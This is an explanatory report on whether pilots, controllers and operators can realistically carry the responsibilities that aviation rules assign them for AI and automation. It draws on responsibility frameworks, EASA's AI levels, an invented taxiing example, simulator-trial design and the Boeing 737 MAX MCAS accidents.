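# Can pilots, controllers and operators carry the responsibilities they are assigned for aviation AI?

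## Who answers for a flight, and what the duty presupposes

Aviation AI is software that has learned from data how to do part of the work of flying aircraft or managing air traffic, such as guiding an aircraft down to the runway by camera or predicting how fast an airliner will climb. It joins a much larger stock of conventional automation, such as autopilots and flight management computers, which follow explicit rules written by engineers. Under aviation law, people and organisations, never the machine, are answerable for a flight, whichever kind of automation it uses.

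A system's end users are the people who work with it in operation, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and remote supervisors of drones. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as an airline, a drone operator or an air navigation service provider (the body that runs air traffic control). The provider, usually an aircraft or avionics manufacturer, designs the system and places it on the market.

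### The pilot, the airline and the controller

US law gives the pilot in command both responsibility for a flight and the authority to carry it out. Under section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency demands, but must explain the deviation in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for a report.

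The international counterpart is *Annex 2* (2024), the rules of the air issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The operator designates a pilot-in-command for the flight, who is responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot-in-command therefore stays responsible while a colleague or an autopilot flies. The pilot-in-command also has final authority over the aircraft, and nothing in the rules removes the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision. Before departure, the pilot must become familiar with "all available information" relevant to the operation. The word "available" matters because a pilot can study only what the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities have supplied.

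In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, explained what section 91.3 means for automation. She said a person can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. In her reading, this also applies to remote pilots, however much automation they use.

The airline also has duties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operations* rules make it, as the holder of an operating certificate, responsible for operational control, meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. For domestic flights, the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* makes the captain and an aircraft dispatcher, who works for the airline on the ground, jointly responsible for planning the flight and releasing it. The dispatcher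 then monitors the flight's progress, issues any information necessary for its safety, and cancels or redispatches it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires both to sign the release, and they may do so only if both believe that the flight can be made safely.

An employer can also weaken a captain's authority by pressing for a flight to continue, even though the captain still has the final say in law. An FAA advisory circular on operational control records that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

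Air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the order that governs their work, states that the air traffic control system's primary purpose is to prevent collisions, and requires controllers to "give first priority to separating aircraft" and to issuing safety alerts. Parts of the order explicitly allow for human limits. Controllers must provide additional services only when the work situation permits, and the accepted obstacles include traffic volume, surveillance quality, workload and the "physical inability to scan and detect". They must warn a pilot of unsafe proximity to terrain or another aircraft only once they are aware of the danger. The order gives no comparable list of obstacles for the duty to separate aircraft. It also requires controllers to prefer automated procedures to manual ones when workload, communications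 and equipment allow, so a controller's reliance on automation is partly the employer's choice.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Statements such as "the captain is responsible" conflate several claims. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose an aircraft runs off a wet runway after the first officer, the junior of the two pilots, brakes late.

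*Causal responsibility* concerns what brought the event about, which includes both the late braking and the water on the runway. For Porter and colleagues, a cause is any necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) treats causal responsibility as a matter of degree and uses information theory to measure how much the person's actions contributed to the result. The graded sense is more useful for automation, since a pilot who presses a button at a machine's prompting is a cause of what follows but may have had little influence on it.

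*Role responsibility* means the duties that a rule, contract or procedure assigns to a post. The captain had this responsibility for the whole landing, although the first officer was braking. *Legal liability* means that someone can be punished or face a claim for compensation. *Moral responsibility* is the kind people mean when they ask who deserves blame.

These senses of responsibility are connected, but being responsible in one sense does not establish responsibility in another. In the framework of Porter and colleagues, liability requires both a causal contribution and a breach of a legal duty, and even both may not be enough. A person is morally responsible only if they were a cause of the event, were able in practice to choose otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. The AI system can have tasks, but it cannot have legal or moral duties, because it is neither a legal person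 nor a moral agent.

Whether pilots, controllers and operators can carry the responsibilities the rules assign them is a question about role responsibility, and it can be asked before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues offer four criteria for a sound assignment. The duty should be clear, suit the context, be practically achievable given the person's capabilities and the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Automation strains the third criterion most. As an example of a duty that fails it, they cite expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle on the road instantaneously.

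A badly assigned role also distorts how people judge an accident afterwards. Blame gathers on the operator nearest to the event, who was meant to be the last safeguard and visibly failed. Porter and colleagues use two terms from earlier literature for this, "moral crumple zone" where the operator absorbs the blame and "liability sink" where the operator absorbs the legal consequences. They cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. Porter and colleagues think the driver had certainly been negligent, but that it was unfair for her to carry the liability alone. An assignment can be partly sound when the person is able to fulfil some of the duty but not all of it.

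### What a person needs in order to do the duty

A person can fulfil a duty of this kind only if they have authority, information and practical ability. *Authority* is the permission and the technical means to direct, override or switch off the system. *Information* is what the person knows, or can learn in time, about the system's state, limits and planned actions. *Practical ability* is the time, skill, attention and physical means to act effectively in the given scenario. Moral responsibility requires control and foresight. Authority and practical ability correspond roughly to control, and information to foresight.

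Each of these can be missing. Suppose, for example, that a learned system is using camera images to fly an airliner to the runway, and the captain must break off the approach if it becomes unsafe.

- Authority is absent if the system stops accepting the captain's command to climb away below a certain height. The captain may see the danger perfectly well and can do nothing about it.
- If the command works but no instrument shows that glare has degraded the camera picture, the captain lacks information.
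- Practical ability is absent if the command works and a warning does appear, but so late that no trained pilot could react before the aircraft hits the ground.

The rulebook may be identical in all three versions, and the captain is "the final authority" in each.

Practical ability is the easiest of the three to overestimate, because it depends on how people perform after long stretches in which nothing happens. Pritchett called human operators "poor monitors", citing a 1951 National Research Council report. She argued that most automation cannot detect its own limits and alert the supervisor, who therefore has to wait for a rare failure, notice it despite an incomplete view of the system, and recover using hand-flying skills that fade from lack of use.

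In the same talk, Pritchett also made a good case for keeping a pilot in that position. Technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights, and crews usually deal with them as part of the job. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails and the pilots cannot resolve it, but that figure leaves out all the flights on which they do. Her two points are consistent if ability depends on the task. Pilots do well when they are busy flying and fixing things, but badly when their only task is to watch. Whether a rule can reasonably name the pilot as the last safeguard therefore depends on which of these jobs the design leaves to the pilot.

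A person who must answer for an outcome but lacks the authority to control it is in a *responsibility-authority double bind*. A remote supervisor would be in one if she had to answer for a drone's whole route but her console only let her end the flight. Douer and Meyer list the double bind as one reason why a person's actual influence may not match their role, and they add two that granting more authority will not fix. An opaque system can leave a fully authorised operator unable to work out which action is needed. Chance can also affect the outcome so much that even a free and well-judged intervention hardly changes the odds of a bad one. In any of these situations, they note, the law may still treat the person as fully responsible.

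*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can prevent people from carrying out an assigned responsibility even when they have the authority, information and time to do so. It is not only the individual's fault, because a deployer that encourages staff to defer to a system helps produce it.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to specify in advance how much authority a person keeps when working with a machine-learning system. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning sets out a scale for this, on which authority means the ability to make decisions without approval from the other member of the human-machine team. The paper is early guidance for companies seeking approval, not binding law, and it came before the EU AI Act and EASA's own proposals of 2025 and 2026.

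| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | EASA's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Organising or predicting information for the user |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
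| 2B | Takes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | One operator watching a fleet of drones and terminating a flight after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | Not applicable | None given |

At Level 1 the end user makes every decision. At Level 2A the system may select and carry out actions, but the end user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B the system makes some decisions relatively independently, but the end user can still intervene in every action. At Level 3A the system has the authority to decide, and a person may override it only for selected decisions, when safety or security requires it. At Level 3B no person is involved.

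In EASA's paper, the end user at Level 2 remains accountable for the operation throughout, even though their authority drops from full at Level 2A to partial at Level 2B. EASA treats accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. It accepts only for Level 3 that the transfer of authority to the machine requires fresh consideration of who is accountable.

EASA's example of Level 2B teamwork shows how a pilot could be accountable for a task assigned to the system. During a descent, the system manages the speed, while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles. If the speed goes wrong, the pilot is still accountable. This arrangement is defensible as long as the pilot really can step in, and EASA makes the ability to intervene in every decision or action a strong prerequisite for Level 2. EASA also expects the company seeking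 approval to document each end user's role, responsibilities, training and skills, so a regulator can at least examine the assumptions about that person.

A system's EASA level does not show whether the pilot could have stepped in on a given day. The level is fixed by the most capable thing the system does, while a person's chance of intervening changes from minute to minute. Conventional automation has no level, because EASA classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model. For both an old autopilot and a new virtual co-pilot, someone has to examine the actual situation to judge whether the person could have done what the rule required.

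## How to test an assignment of responsibility

An assignment of responsibility is sound if the person it names could do what the duty demands in the situation for which the duty exists. Six steps are enough to check one:

1. Write the duty as an action that an observer could see happen or fail to happen.
2. Fix the scenario, including the failure that calls for the action.
3. List the authority, the information and the time that the action needs.
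4. Compare the list with what the person has in that scenario.
5. Try it out with people like those who will do the job.
6. If they fall short, give the duty to someone else, redesign the system or restrict its use, and run the test again.

Writing the duty as an action takes some work, because legal duties mostly specify outcomes. Porter and colleagues distinguish between being responsible for a decision, an action, an omission and a consequence. Keeping the aircraft off the runway is a consequence, and it depends on the controller, the brakes and any ice on the taxiway as well as on the captain. A corresponding action would be "press the brake pedals at least 15 m before the stop line", and a cockpit recording would show whether the captain did it. A broad legal duty breaks down into many such actions, and a captain may be able to do some but not others.

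The test scenario has to include a failure, because any supervisor looks adequate while the system is working and doing most of the task. It also has to include the person's ordinary workload, since a remote supervisor who could rescue a drone when watching only that one may not notice it is in trouble when watching ten.

### An invented example: the missed stop line

Suppose an AI system steers and brakes an airliner as it taxis to the runway, using cameras to find the painted lines where the aircraft must stop. EASA (2025) included a Boeing investigation of AI-based automatic taxiing in the programme of its AI Days conference, but the scenario and all the numbers below are invented.

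The captain supervises and can brake at any moment by pressing the pedals. On a busy morning the system fails to detect a stop line 60 m ahead, with an active runway beyond it. The aircraft is moving at 7.7 m/s, or about 15 knots.

An aircraft moving at speed *v* with a steady deceleration *a* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 7.7 m/s and 2 m/s² that is 14.8 m, so braking must begin within the next 45.2 m, which the aircraft covers in 5.9 seconds. In that time the captain has to notice that the system is not going to stop the aircraft, understand that this is an error, and brake. She has the authority to do so, since the pedals override the system. Whether she has enough time depends on the display and on her other work.

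Suppose the display marks the system's next planned stopping point and the captain has nothing else to do. She takes 2 seconds to notice there is no mark at the line, 1.5 seconds to be sure there should be one, and 1 second to get the brakes working. That adds up to 4.5 seconds, and the aircraft stops about 10 m before the line.

If she also has to check a revised departure clearance while the aircraft is taxiing, she looks up later and takes 4 seconds to notice the missing mark. The total is then 6.5 seconds, and the aircraft stops about 5 m past the line.

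In the next case, she is free of the clearance, but the display shows only that automatic taxiing is on. She can no longer see what the system is going to do, so her only clue is that the aircraft doesn't slow down where it normally would. If the system normally brakes gently, at 1 m/s², it would start 29.6 m before the line. At that point she has 1.9 seconds to start braking, but she needs 4.5, so the aircraft stops about 20 m past the line. Braking harder, at 3 m/s², would have given her only 0.6 seconds more.

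An airline might respond by limiting the taxi speed to 5 m/s. The limit works well when the display shows the planned stop, even for the busy captain, but it hardly helps with the poorer display. A slower aircraft normally starts to brake closer to the line, so the captain notices the error later and has only 1.3 seconds to respond.

| Display | Captain | Speed | Time available | Time needed | Where the aircraft stops |
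|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the next stop | Free to watch | 7.7 m/s | 5.9 s | 4.5 s | About 10 m before the line |
| Marks the next stop | Checking a clearance | 7.7 m/s | 5.9 s | 6.5 s | About 5 m past it |
| Shows the mode only | Free to watch | 7.7 m/s | 1.9 s | 4.5 s | About 20 m past it |
| Marks the next stop | Checking a clearance | 5 m/s | 10.8 s | 6.5 s | About 21 m before it |
| Shows the mode only | Free to watch | 5 m/s | 1.3 s | 4.5 s | About 16 m past it |

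The captain's legal duty, authority and skill are the same in every row. But the result for the busy captain at 7.7 m/s depends on a margin of about half a second, so an airline should not rely on guessed reaction times to decide it.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) adopts a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues for comparing what a duty requires with what the person has. Ability should be no smaller than authority, and authority should be no smaller than responsibility. The three are not amounts on a common scale, so they are easier to compare as lists of tasks. Everything a person must answer for should be on the list of things they may control, and everything on that list should be something they can do.

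Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues define ability broadly. It includes the skill to perceive what the system and its surroundings are doing, to analyse that information, and to decide and act. It also includes tools and time, so a car that alerts its driver at the last second has reduced the driver's ability. The busy captain at 7.7 m/s has the authority and the responsibility to brake but not enough ability, so the assignment fails.

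The rule explains why giving someone the final say is a poor remedy by itself. A driver with final authority over a fully autonomous car may be unable to exercise that authority because she has lost track of the situation or her skills have faded. Giving her the authority can even do harm if it leads everyone else to believe that somebody is in control.

The rule that authority must never exceed ability is too strict for aviation if taken literally. The law lets a pilot deviate from the rules as far as an emergency requires, even in an emergency no pilot could survive. Removing that authority would make nobody safer. The rule is more useful if one starts from the duty and asks whether the person has both the authority and the ability to carry it out.

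Flight envelope protection, which blocks control inputs that would take an aircraft outside its safe operating limits, deliberately reduces the pilot's authority. Under the rule, the pilot's responsibility should shrink too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only humans can have responsibility, so the part the pilot loses has to go to the engineers, managers and others who determine how the system behaves, not to the software.

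### Tracing the other people involved

Identifying where responsibility could go requires knowing who else shapes the outcome. Ryan, Porter and colleagues adapted older diagrams of operational tasks for this purpose in *What's my role?* (2024), and the University of York team developed the diagrams further in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*.

The diagrams contain actors, tasks and resources. An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system. A resource is something one actor produces and another uses, such as a warning or a set of training data. Lines show who has which task, who uses which resource and who is subordinate to whom.

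The analyst draws one diagram of the system as planned and another of how it could fail. To make the second, the analyst applies guidewords such as "late", "missing" and "insufficient" to the tasks and resources, and works out how each failure would affect everyone further along. Ryan and colleagues also draw on earlier work that looks for faults in the assignment itself, such as a task assigned to nobody, assigned to two people, or never communicated to its owner.

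When a task fails, the analyst records which other kind of responsibility the actor's role has turned into. An AI system can only become a cause of the failure, while a person or an institution can also become answerable for it, meaning that others may reasonably ask them to justify what they did. Ryan and colleagues chose the term "answerable" because it leaves open whether the person deserves blame, and accident reporting gets worse when people expect to be blamed for speaking up.

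They applied the method to the 2018 Uber crash, which involved a learned perception system. The classifier repeatedly relabelled the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and each change erased the information about her path, so the system could not predict where she was going. It had limited ability to brake on its own and relied on the safety driver, who was distracted and intervened too late. The diagram also shows an inadequate risk assessment, poor monitoring of drivers' attention, and a safety assessment that the federal regulator had left voluntary. Each of these failures placed more of the risk on the driver. An operator becomes a liability sink in this way because her late intervention is easier to see than the decisions, spread across an organisation, that made it likely.

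In the taxi example, the captain is responsible only for the late braking. The provider's detector misses the line, the display may give too little information about the next stop, and the airline has scheduled a clearance check during the taxi.

The Uber diagram drew on a published accident investigation. For a future system, the analyst has to imagine the failures, as Ryan and colleagues did for a tool that predicts complications of diabetes. They traced how gaps in poorer patients' records could bias its predictions, and added tasks to reduce the effect. The diagrams do not include probabilities or times, so they can show that the airline contributed to the captain's problem, but not whether she has 5.9 seconds or 1.9.

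### When one party acts and another answers

Amy Pritchett has worked on a simpler check, which identifies who performs each function and who is responsible for the result. If the two differ, whoever is responsible also has to monitor the work, even if no procedure includes that task.

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, built the check into a computer simulation. They use "authority" more narrowly than this report does, to mean being the agent required to carry out a task. In their scenario, three airliners descended towards a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and two streams of traffic merged on the way. Three flight crews and one controller shared eight functions, such as controlling speed and managing the route.

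Ijtsma and colleagues simulated five ways of dividing authority between air and ground, each combined with five ways of dividing responsibility. In 20 of the 25 combinations, there was at least one mismatch, meaning that one agent carried out a task for which another was responsible. For each mismatch, the simulation added a monitoring task for the responsible agent.

Giving the crews more tasks raised their workload and lowered the controller's. But when monitoring was included, the total demand on each agent depended more on who was responsible for the work than on who did it. A controller who hands over tasks can therefore remain nearly as busy if she still has to monitor them all.

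The simulated crews and controller acted at once and never made a mistake. This is a strength in one respect, because if even they have too much to do, no amount of training will make the workload manageable for real crews and controllers. However, the monitoring tasks were empty placeholders. The simulation could count them but could not show whether a person doing them would notice anything.

Monitoring load is only one of the problems that can arise when people and machines divide work. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) proposes measures for eight such problems, including workload, interruptions by automation and operation outside the conditions the automation can handle. Analysts can take these measurements from computer models, simulators with human participants or real operations. They need to look at the measures together because improving one may worsen another.

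The taxi system stops the aircraft, but the captain is responsible for the stop, so she has to check the system at every line along the route. If the airline's planners treat the taxi as a quiet time for reading clearances, they have overlooked this work.

### Measuring how much influence the person has

A person may monitor carefully and still have little effect on what happens. The ResQu model of Douer and Meyer gives that effect a number. Let *Y* be the automation's output and *Z* the action that finally takes place. The human share of causal responsibility is

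*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H*(*Z*), the entropy of the action, measures how uncertain the action is. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible actions, where *p* is the probability of each. It is 0 if the same action always happens, and 1 bit if there are two equally likely actions. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains when the automation's output is known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human, because their model has no other source of uncertainty. The score is 0 if the output fully determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the output.

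Suppose an alert occurs in 20 per cent of cases, and the operator acts on 90 per cent of alerts and in 5 per cent of cases without one.

- The operator acts in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22 per cent of all cases. The entropy of a 22–78 split is 0.760 bits.
- After an alert the split is 90–10, with an entropy of 0.469 bits. Without an alert it is 95–5, with an entropy of 0.286 bits. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.323 bits.
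- The score is 0.323 / 0.760, or about 0.42.

Douer and Meyer analysed an idealised weapon system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. The operator makes the final decisions and uses all the information as well as possible. The operator's share of responsibility depended mainly on how well the machine could tell targets from non-targets compared with the operator. When the machine was more than twice as good, the share fell below 20 per cent, although the operator still made every final decision. When the two were equally good and both fairly accurate, it was between 40 and 60 per cent.

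If a strict procedure prescribes one action for each indication and the operator always follows it, the automation's output determines the action and the score is 0. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) found the same result in an Israeli dairy where the operator was free to disagree with the automation. Sensors there alert the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator then starts a cleaning cycle. If the alert is false, detergent goes into the milk.

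False alerts were rare, at about 1 in 4,000. The operators estimated that they could judge a tank's state on their own with 90 per cent accuracy. Even when an operator suspected that a tank was full, the alert was still 99.8 per cent likely to be right. Flushing a full tank cost 5,040 shekels, and inspecting an empty one cost 750 in lost production. A suspicious operator would therefore lose about 748 shekels on average by inspecting and 11 by complying. The best policy was always to comply, which gave the operator a score of 0.

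Douer and colleagues then described a case to five employees in which an operator had complied with a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator thought the man bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them. One person in each job is too few to show how managers generally think, but the answers illustrate well how someone who acted sensibly can become a liability sink.

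The supervisor's reason was that the operator could have called him back to ask. A ResQu score is an average over many cases, so it cannot be used to answer an objection about one morning.

A high score can also mislead, because random disagreement with the automation raises it. If the operator who scored 0.42 became erratic, ignoring 30 per cent of alerts at random and acting in 25 per cent of the cases without one, her score would rise to 0.89. An operator who tossed a coin each time would score 1. The measure shows how far an operator's actions depart from the automation's output, but not whether they depart from it at the right moments.

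ResQu also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer found that an operator who must approve each action can score the same as one who can only veto it, because both designs provide the same information. For the captain approaching the stop line, that difference could determine whether the aircraft crosses it. A low score for someone with a heavy duty is a warning that the assignment needs a closer look, but a high score should not count as a pass.

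### Trying it with real crews

None of these methods replaces measuring what people do. The pilot reaction times assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX proved unreliable, and the half-second assumed in the taxi example is no more reliable.

A simulator trial should use line pilots, who fly an airline's ordinary schedule, rather than the manufacturer's test pilots, who know the system far better than most of its users will. The participants should have only the training the airline intends to give. A trial of the taxi system would also need ordinary interruptions, such as radio calls, checklists and a changed clearance at an awkward moment.

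The pilots must not know which failure is coming or when. Only a pilot's first encounter with a failure should count, because the failure won't surprise her again and her second response will be closer to a rehearsed one. Many runs should contain no failure. Some should contain misleading cues, to catch captains who would otherwise pass the test by braking at everything.

The organisers should write down the pass criteria before the first run. In the taxi example, the criteria might be that the aircraft stops before the line, that the captain brakes needlessly on no more than a stated share of normal runs, and that at least a stated share of crews succeed. Otherwise the organisers may see a captain stop 2 m past the line and then decide that 2 m was acceptable.

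A trial needs many crews to show that failure is rare. If 30 out of 30 crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 crews with no failures. Few trials of such a specific event will be that large, so a safety argument that needs the captain to succeed 99 times in 100 will usually lack the evidence.

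Pilots in a simulator also know they are in a trial, and are probably more alert than they would be after hundreds of uneventful taxis. A failed trial is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one.

### What certification requires of the flight deck

Section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes part of this test a condition for certifying a large aeroplane. The European specification CS 25.1302 is very similar. Both cover equipment that the crew uses from their normal seats. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, must show that qualified and trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks that go with the equipment's intended function, both with each item individually and with the items in combination.

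The requirements correspond closely to authority, information and practical ability:

- The crew must have the controls and the information that their tasks need.
- Both must be clear, and the crew must be able to reach and use them in a way that suits the urgency, frequency and duration of the task.
- Where safety depends on it, the crew must be able to see the effects of their own actions on the aircraft.
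- The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, the design must help the crew to manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service. This does not extend to poor manual flying, recklessness, malice or actions under duress.

The display that shows only that automatic taxiing is on would be hard to defend under these rules, because the captain cannot see in time whether the system is going to stop. Predictability is harder to assess for a learned system. A camera-based detector may find thousands of lines and then miss one, and its engineers may not be able to list in advance the conditions that cause a miss.

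The rule sets no general figure for how many seconds a crew must have, so the applicant has to justify one for each task. It also covers flight deck design, not how an airline runs its operation. A manufacturer could satisfy it with a good display and a sensible workload estimate, and an airline could then undo the result by having its captains check clearances while taxiing.

### Reassigning, redesigning and restricting

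If the trial confirms the calculation and the busy captain overruns the line, the duty could move to the first officer, but this helps only if he can see the planned stop and is not occupied with the same clearance. If both pilots have the duty, each may rely on the other to watch. For errors that develop too fast for any crew to catch, the duty belongs with the provider, which would have to show that the detector misses lines rarely enough to operate without a human backup.

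A redesign can start with the information the system gives the pilot. In a talk reported by Aerospace America, Pritchett asked for automation that announces what it is doing and why, detects when it is reaching its limits, and signals that it needs help. She also suggested giving machines some of the dull work, such as routine radio calls and broad system checks, and leaving the flying to pilots. A taxi system designed this way would show its next stop, warn the captain when glare degrades the camera picture, and perhaps do the clearance check for her.

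A more thorough redesign would reverse the default, so that the aircraft stopped at every line unless the captain released it. If the captain was distracted, the aircraft would then stop in front of the runway instead of on it. The system would have to get the positions of the lines from an airport map, because it cannot stop for a line that its cameras have missed.

Restrictions limit the conditions in which the system may operate, which engineers call its operational design domain. The airline could keep to the 5 m/s limit, use the system only in good visibility, or forbid other tasks within a set distance of a runway. As the taxi figures showed, a restriction that works with one display may have almost no effect with another.

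Each of these changes alters the captain's work, so the test has to start again. If a captain must press a button to release the aircraft at each of fifteen stop lines between the gate and the runway, they may soon be pressing it out of habit.

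## Boeing 737 MAX: pilots made the safeguard for a system they had not been told about

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed after a bad reading from one sensor on each plane led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit farmland south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

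The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional automation, not a learned system. In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and stop a false activation. Yet MCAS was largely unknown before the Lion Air crash, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

### How one sensor could move the tail

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. On the 737 the whole stabiliser pivots, and its angle, called the trim, sets the pitch that the aircraft holds when nobody touches the control column. Pulling or pushing the column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is trimmed too far nose-down, a pilot can hold the nose up only by pulling continuously.

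The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the design in 2019. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing found that the MAX's larger engines and their new housings tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which worked as follows:

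1. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack.
2. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the reading from either sensor passed a threshold that varied with speed.
3. It turned the stabiliser to push the nose down. On the accident flights the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to where it had been.
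5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed nose down again.

When the angle of attack really was too high, MCAS's nose-down trim lowered the nose, and the reading that had triggered it fell. But when a sensor failed, its reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did, so MCAS could keep adding nose-down trim for as long as the pilots kept removing it.

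Each full activation moved the stabiliser a long way. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the rate as 0.27 degrees a second. In nine seconds the stabiliser moved from 4.6 to 2.1 units. One unit is one degree, 4 is neutral, and lower settings push the nose down.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A manufacturer seeking certification rates each potential failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating affects how strict the requirements are for equipment, crew procedures and training. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category for unlikely failures that reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload.

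That rating depended on what the crew would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made these assumptions, among others:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
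- They would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing's assumptions were the same for all its models and consistent with the regulations and FAA guidance. In that guidance, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action", so heavy forces would not last for any significant time. In its final report on the MAX, the US House Transportation Committee described a simulator response that took longer than Boeing had assumed.

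Boeing had also tested the assumptions in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, and pilots responded. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and its rating stayed the same.

These sessions left out the failure that would set MCAS off, a false angle-of-attack reading. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and feel the column getting heavier, all of which pointed to the stabiliser. But a false angle-of-attack reading also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit and activates the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing did not simulate any of these effects. It told the NTSB that it had wanted to study the response to an MCAS activation, whatever the cause.

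The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Neither the written assessment nor the simulator tests examined how a crew would decide which procedure to do first. FAA researchers had already found in 1996 that secondary alerts could make it hard for a crew to work out what had failed. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a given design.

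A provider of a learned system could repeat this mistake. It might test whether pilots can take over from a camera-based landing system by switching off the guidance in a simulator. In service, the guidance may fail because of glare or heavy rain, which also obscure the pilots' own view of the runway, so taking over would be harder than it was in the test.

### Lion Air 610

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault immediately before the accident flight. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered with electric trim, and this happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

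The captain then used the two cut-out switches to disconnect electric power from the stabiliser. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and flew to their destination using the hand-operated trim wheel.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that sets how heavy the control column feels. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the entry in the aircraft's defect record was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault before the next flight.

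On Lion Air 610, the stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off. The captain's display showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's, and the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, and five seconds later MCAS moved it again.

The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This kept MCAS off, because it worked only with the flaps retracted, but nobody had told the pilots that. They retracted the flaps again, and over the next six minutes MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every movement with electric trim, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, as Euronews (2019) reported.

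The pilots had enough authority over the stabiliser to counter MCAS. Their trim switches overrode it every time they used them, and the cut-out switches would have stopped it altogether.
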